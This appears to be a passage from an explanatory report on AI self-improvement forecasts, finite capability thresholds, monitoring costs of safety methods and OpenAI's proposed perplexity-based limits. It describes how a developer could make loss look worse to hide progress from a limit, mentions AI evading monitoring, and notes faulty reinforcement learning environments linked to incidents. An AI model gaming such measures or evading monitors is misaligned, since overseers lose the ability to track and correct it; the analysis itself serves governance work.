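Lambert, an AI researcher, expects friction to undermine all three. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, but building a leading model requires making many changes work together. A model with a lower loss is not always more useful, and adding agents leads to more repeated work. He predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

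The results from later in 2026 partly support him. OpenAI's agents were much better at monitoring than at writing inference code, and METR's conclusion about Anthropic applies to well-specified tasks. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found that a narrow loop could miss much of the available progress. They trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model design and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. An AI that improved only model design and training methods would have missed nearly two thirds of the doublings in efficiency, although AI can also help select and produce data.

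Friction slows a loop but does not necessarily stop it from accelerating. If a loop has a strength of 1.5 before losses, it still accelerates after a 20% loss, which leaves 1.2, but not after a 40% loss, which leaves 0.9. Lambert gives reasons to expect losses but does not measure them. He also quotes an argument by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. The evidence given is that patents per person peaked in the late nineteenth century. This is a weak guide to AI because patents differ greatly in value and AI can increase the number of researchers.

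His prediction of linear progress also depends on the scale, because progress that is linear in ECI points can be exponential in the odds of success. Even on the ECI scale, the slope has increased, which fits a linear trend only if the slope rose once and then stayed constant.

### What the data support

The measurements support a faster research loop over the range of capability that companies have reached so far. They do not identify the form of the growth curve beyond it. For example, suppose that progress had a pace of 1 before October 2025 and that the next year brought 1.9 years' worth of progress at that pace. All four curves below fit this result:

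| Pace after October 2025 | Pace one year later | Progress in the second year, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps once and stays constant | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Rises in a straight line | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Rises exponentially | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Rises hyperbolically | 4.3 | Passes every finite level within four months |

More frequent measurements over the next year or two would help distinguish these curves, but data from a limited stretch of a curve cannot establish a singularity. Forecasts of finite milestones require less evidence than that. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. This forecast could hold under several of the curves, though a bottleneck could prevent it.

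The generation time is more informative about a singularity, because Ord showed that it would have to approach zero for one to occur. gw estimates from public information that five or six months passed between OpenAI's March pretraining advance and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the largest training runs take three or four months. At least for this part of the loop, each round still takes months.

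## How should forecasters define "arbitrarily capable"?

Forecasters should replace "arbitrarily capable" with a finite level on a named measure, a date and a probability. Anyone who claims that a safety method works at every level of capability should also state how the resources it requires increase with the level.

### Three meanings

People use "arbitrarily capable", "unbounded" and "in the limit" in at least three ways. Some people use them to make a claim about every finite level. Ord writes that hyperbolic growth takes capability past "every finite level" before the singularity date. He also says that a process following d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A* "would always have more room for improvement", even after an arbitrarily long time, meaning any finite time, however long. Neither statement requires an infinitely capable AI.

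Other uses describe a completed limit. When Ord summarises the speed explosion, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last, he says it would end with "infinite AI labour and infinite computational efficiency". He calls this a toy model and explains why it is impractical. But his wording assigns a value to the end of the series, and the doublings alone do not determine that value.

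"Arbitrarily capable" often just means "very capable". In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on superintelligence. They warn that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A finite system could be vastly beyond our understanding.

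A formal definition can cover very different events. Jafari and colleagues define a singularity as either capability or only its rate of increase going to infinity at a finite date. In the second case, capability itself approaches a finite level. For example, the curve *A* = 10 − √(1 − *t*) rises from 9 to 10 as *t* goes from 0 to 1, and its slope becomes infinite at *t* = 1. An AI on this curve would meet the definition, although its capability would never exceed 10.

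Forecasters can find out which meaning an argument depends on by replacing "arbitrarily capable" with a large number, such as a trillion times today's level. If the argument still works with that number alone, the phrase only meant "very capable". If it works for any one number but depends on all of them, it is about every finite level. If it fails for every number, it depends on a completed limit.

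### A finished explosion is not omniscience

An intelligence explosion could stop long before it reached the limits of intelligence. Ord warns that people sometimes assume it would stop only at those limits, and then model the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational. Even an optimal reasoner could lose a game to an opponent with a large enough advantage.

Chaotic systems would also limit an AI's predictions. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An AI with measurements a thousand times as accurate could forecast about 20 days further ahead, and a millionfold improvement would add only 40 days. Extending the forecast by a year would require doubling the accuracy about 180 times.

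Assuming omniscience can also distort safety planning. A planner might abandon a security measure because a perfect reasoner would defeat it, even though the real AI could not. Or they might wrongly trust an AI's decisions because a perfectly rational agent would not make mistakes.

### Probabilities for finite levels

With *C*(*t*) for capability on a named measure, a forecaster can state:

P(*C*(*t*) > *L*) = *q*. The probability that capability exceeds level *L* at date *t* is *q*.

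People can check forecasts of this kind against what happens. If a forecaster gives each of many such events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should happen. But no finite record could refute the claim that capability will eventually pass every level, because any level not yet passed might still be passed later.

Giving probabilities for several levels also shows whether the forecaster gives any probability to a completed infinity. Suppose the probability that capability exceeds *L* on a certain date is 50% when *L* is a thousand, 20% when it is a million and 1% when it is a trillion, and keeps falling towards zero as *L* rises. This forecast gives no probability to infinite capability. If the probability never fell below 10%, however high the level, the forecast would give infinite capability at least a 10% chance on that date.

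### Better than people at what?

Forecasters should also replace "better than humans at everything" with a finite claim, such as that an AI will do at least as well as the best human experts on each task in a specified list. The claim should specify how much time and computing the AI may use, and what time and tools the experts have. An AI that matches a mathematician in an hour is very different from one that needs a data centre for a year.

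Jafari and colleagues specify the measure using a finite set of benchmarks with fixed weights, prompts and test sets. They record the AI's loss on each benchmark, which measures how badly it does. They then divide the starting loss by the current loss and take the logarithm of the result. The AI's score is the weighted average of these logarithms. They also recommend repeating the analysis on a second, separate set of benchmarks to see whether the results agree.

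Their measure has a maximum, however, because they give each benchmark a floor below which its loss cannot fall. If every loss starts at twice its floor, the score cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. So if the floors are correct, the growth law in their theorem about finite-time singularities must fail at some point on this scale. A finite threshold still makes sense. In this example, a score of 0.6 means losses are on average about 10% above their floors.

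### Guarantees at every level

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has aimed for methods that scale indefinitely, meaning they would keep working however capable AI became. This goal is attractive because a method that depends on a weakness of current AI, such as people being able to check its answers, may fail at a capability level nobody can identify in advance.

Christiano's aim concerns every finite level of capability and doesn't require an infinitely capable AI to exist. A single method that works at all levels would be enough. If there were only some method for each level, possibly a different one each time, researchers would still have to find the next one in time.

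Either guarantee may be useless if it takes too much computing. Suppose monitoring an AI at today's level, *L* = 1, takes 1% of the computing the AI uses. The table shows three ways this overhead might grow.

| Level *L* | Adds one percentage point per tenfold rise | Doubles per tenfold rise | Grows in proportion to *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10³ | 4% | 8% | 10 times the AI's own computing |
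| 10⁶ | 7% | 64% | 10,000 times |
| 10¹² | 13% | 41 times | 10¹⁰ times |

All three methods work at every finite level. But a developer willing to spend 20% could use the method in the first cost column up to level 10¹⁹, the second up to about level 21,000, and the third only up to level 20. A claim that a method "scales" should therefore include a cost curve and the highest level its users could afford.

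### Asymptotic and concrete security

Cryptographers make a similar distinction between two kinds of guarantee. Asymptotic security describes what happens as the key length *n* grows. A scheme is asymptotically secure if, for every attack whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the probability of success eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and every other such bound. The definition does not specify how long a key must be before this protection begins.

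Concrete security gives numbers for a particular key, such as "no attack that takes at most 2⁸⁰ steps succeeds with probability above one in a billion".

Suppose that the best attack on a scheme with an *n*-bit key takes *n*² seconds and succeeds with probability 2^(100−*n*), or with certainty if *n* is 100 or less. The scheme is asymptotically secure, but with a 100-bit key the attack always succeeds within three hours. With a 180-bit key, it takes nine hours and succeeds about once in 10²⁴ attempts. Someone choosing a key length needs these figures, which the asymptotic guarantee does not provide.

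Asymptotic results can still guide research. Ord notes that the theory of what computers can calculate is very useful, even though its distinctions disappear when inputs are limited to a finite list, because a look-up table could then supply every answer. Likewise, a proof that an alignment method works at every capability level could show that the method doesn't covertly depend on the AI being weak. Anyone relying on the method for a particular system would first need a concrete version of the result that states the capability level, the resources required and the probability of failure.

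### Putting probabilities on ceilings

A forecast of very high capability also depends on where progress might stop. Ord lists six kinds of limit: those of intelligence itself, resources, a type of hardware (such as silicon chips), a type of algorithm (such as neural networks), training data, and the system that starts the process. Training data, for example, may lack knowledge that people rarely put into words or that depends on context.

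These ceilings rest on different kinds of evidence. For ordinary chips, physics gives a rough upper limit of 17 more doublings in energy efficiency. For algorithms, forecasters have mostly relied on expert guesses. They also have to convert every ceiling to the same measure, because a limit on chip efficiency isn't by itself a limit on capability.

Capability stops at the lowest ceiling, so it can pass a given level only if all six ceilings are above that level. Suppose each ceiling has a 10% chance of being below a million times today's capability. If the six are independent, the chance that capability can pass that level is 0.9⁶, or 53%. The chance is 90% if the ceilings are always below that level together, and 40% if no two ever are. A forecaster who dismisses each ceiling separately as unlikely to matter can therefore greatly overestimate how far progress will go.

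Some ceilings may be temporary. A new type of chip would remove the limit set by silicon, and researchers could collect missing training data. A forecast should therefore give both the height of a ceiling and the probability that it holds until a certain date.

### A worked forecast

Suppose capability starts at 1 and follows the curve *A* = (1 − 0.1*t*)^(−10), which has a singularity at ten years. When capability reaches a ceiling, it stays there. The ceiling is 10³, 10⁶ or 10¹², each with probability one third.

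Without a ceiling, capability reaches level *L* after 10 × (1 − *L*^(−0.1)) years, which is 6.0 years for *L* = 10⁴ and 9.4 years for *L* = 10¹². The table gives capability in each of the three cases.

| Years | Ceiling 10³ | Ceiling 10⁶ | Ceiling 10¹² | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 165 | 165 | 165 | 165 | 165 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 9,537 | 9,537 | 9,537 | 6,691 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 9.8 million | 10⁶ | 3.6 million |
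| 9 | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁹ |
| 9.4 | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 10⁶ | 3.3 × 10¹¹ |

Capability has a two-thirds chance of ever passing 10⁴, and if it does, it takes about six years. From 9.4 years onwards, the median capability is 10⁶ and the mean is about 3.3 × 10¹¹.

Almost all of that mean comes from the highest ceiling. Raising this ceiling from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ would eventually make the mean a thousand times as large without changing the median or the chance of passing 10⁴. Forecasters know least about the highest levels, so a mean depends mostly on the part of the forecast with the weakest evidence.

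Without ceilings, the mean may not exist. If a model assigns even a 1% chance to a singularity before date *t*, it gives no finite value for that 1% of cases. Counting those values as infinite makes the mean infinite, whatever happens in the other 99%.

Mean capability can be infinite even without a singularity before date *t*. Suppose the singularity date *T* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 20 years from now, and capability is *A* = (1 − *t*/*T*)^(−10). At ten years, capability is finite with probability 1. Its median is 59,049, and it has a 66% chance of exceeding 10⁴ and a 6.7% chance of exceeding 10¹². But its mean is infinite because singularity dates just after ten years give such enormous values. Forecasters can still use medians and probabilities in this model, but not calculations based on average capability.

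### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

Altman and Brockman's essay proposes shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. In a short comment with the same title as the essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

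Downes is right that the proposal sets no permanent ceiling. Any limit could later be raised, so the permitted level is potentially infinite. But a finite limit would apply at any time, and it would stay in place as long as developers could not demonstrate adequate safeguards.

More seriously, the limits do not yet have numbers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The essay does say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible basis because people need to be able to monitor them.

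A limit "relative to people" also requires a definition of human ability. If AI may score at most ten times as high as people, and people double their scores by using AI tools, the permitted score doubles too. Forecasters would have to specify whether the limit compares AI with people working alone or with people using such tools. Ratios of scores also don't necessarily match ratios of ability. Lewis notes that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not thereby 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4.

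A complete version of the rule might bar developers from training a system expected to score above *L* on a stated test, with stated computing power, until an independent auditor confirms that the safeguards work. The auditor would need evidence that they also work above *L*. If one round of development can raise the score tenfold, that evidence would have to cover levels up to 10*L*, because tests at level *L* provide little information about the next system.

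Jafari and colleagues discuss controls such as power caps, slower processing and compulsory evaluations. Some of these keep capability below a stated bound, as Altman and Brockman's proposal requires. Others only ensure that capability is finite at every date, so it could still pass any level eventually. Showing that growth has no singularity would therefore not be enough to satisfy the proposal. In the worked forecast, a limit of 10⁴ would affect two thirds of cases, beginning after about six years.

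### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and calls it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements eight days before the essay. On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and called pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

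The most basic problem is that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网, 2026) gives one of Kaplan's examples. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Rescaling perplexity cannot solve this problem, because the two models would stay in the wrong order.

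Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z, but if it gave Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, because the loss on that token is −ln 0.

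Auditors would easily notice a missing letter, but a developer could use a less obvious method. The model could give half its probability to symbols that never appear in the test text, and the developer could block those symbols whenever the model is in use. On the test, the probability of every correct token would halve, so loss would rise by ln 2, or about 0.69. At OpenAI's 2026 pace of 0.156 a year, this would hide more than four years of progress. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to inspect the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal hidden abilities.

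Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence suggests that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica reports that Anthropic also pointed out that developers could use the time to find better training methods.

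Kaplan suggests also tracking models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers a limit is supposed to prevent. A rule could set a separate limit on each, so that a good result on one could not make up for a bad result on another.

Larsen and colleagues support a limit on perplexity despite its faults, because it would slow development and developers could improve the standard later. They think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test text for comparing companies. Mowshowitz also considers the measure useful and thinks changes between models from the same company matter most at first.

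Larsen and colleagues worry more about unused progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year during a two-year limit, a company that then broke the limit could gain a factor of nine almost at once. They would prefer to restrict algorithmic progress as well. They also think further training of existing models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems without breaking the limit on perplexity.

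### Are finite thresholds arbitrary?

Nothing special has to happen at 10⁴ or 10⁶, so any single threshold may seem arbitrary. A forecaster can avoid depending on one by giving probabilities for many levels, so that readers can look up whichever level matters for their decisions.

The lack of a natural scale for AI capability is less of a problem for thresholds than for averages, because to set a threshold, people only have to agree on which systems are more capable than others. If everyone replaces *A* with its logarithm, the level 10⁴ becomes 4, but the chance of passing it is still two thirds, and the median still corresponds to the same system. The mean does change. After 9.4 years in the worked forecast, the mean of *A* is 3.3 × 10¹¹, but the mean of log₁₀ *A* is (3 + 6 + 12)/3 = 7, which corresponds to a capability of 10⁷.

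Even that agreement can be hard to reach, as GPT-4.5 and o3 show. A threshold on an agreed measure may still be a poor guide to what the AI can do. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which of OpenAI's recorded loss levels. Regulators therefore need thresholds tied to particular abilities, such as evading a monitoring system or doing a research team's work without help. They could use loss as an early warning, as long as they kept checking how well it predicted those abilities.

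A list of thresholds may also stop below the levels that matter most. The probability of exceeding the highest threshold includes those levels but does not distinguish between them. In the worked forecast, the probability of exceeding 10⁶ is one third, but someone planning for disasters may also need to know how much worse the outcome might be at 10¹² than just above 10⁶. Adding higher thresholds helps only if there is evidence to support their probabilities.

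The objection is stronger against safety methods that people have tested only up to a finite level. If a method works up to 10⁶ and nobody knows whether it works beyond that, the worked forecast gives a one-in-three chance that AI will exceed the tested level. That is a good reason to look, as Christiano does, for methods that do not depend on a particular level, and to stop development at 10⁶ until someone finds one.
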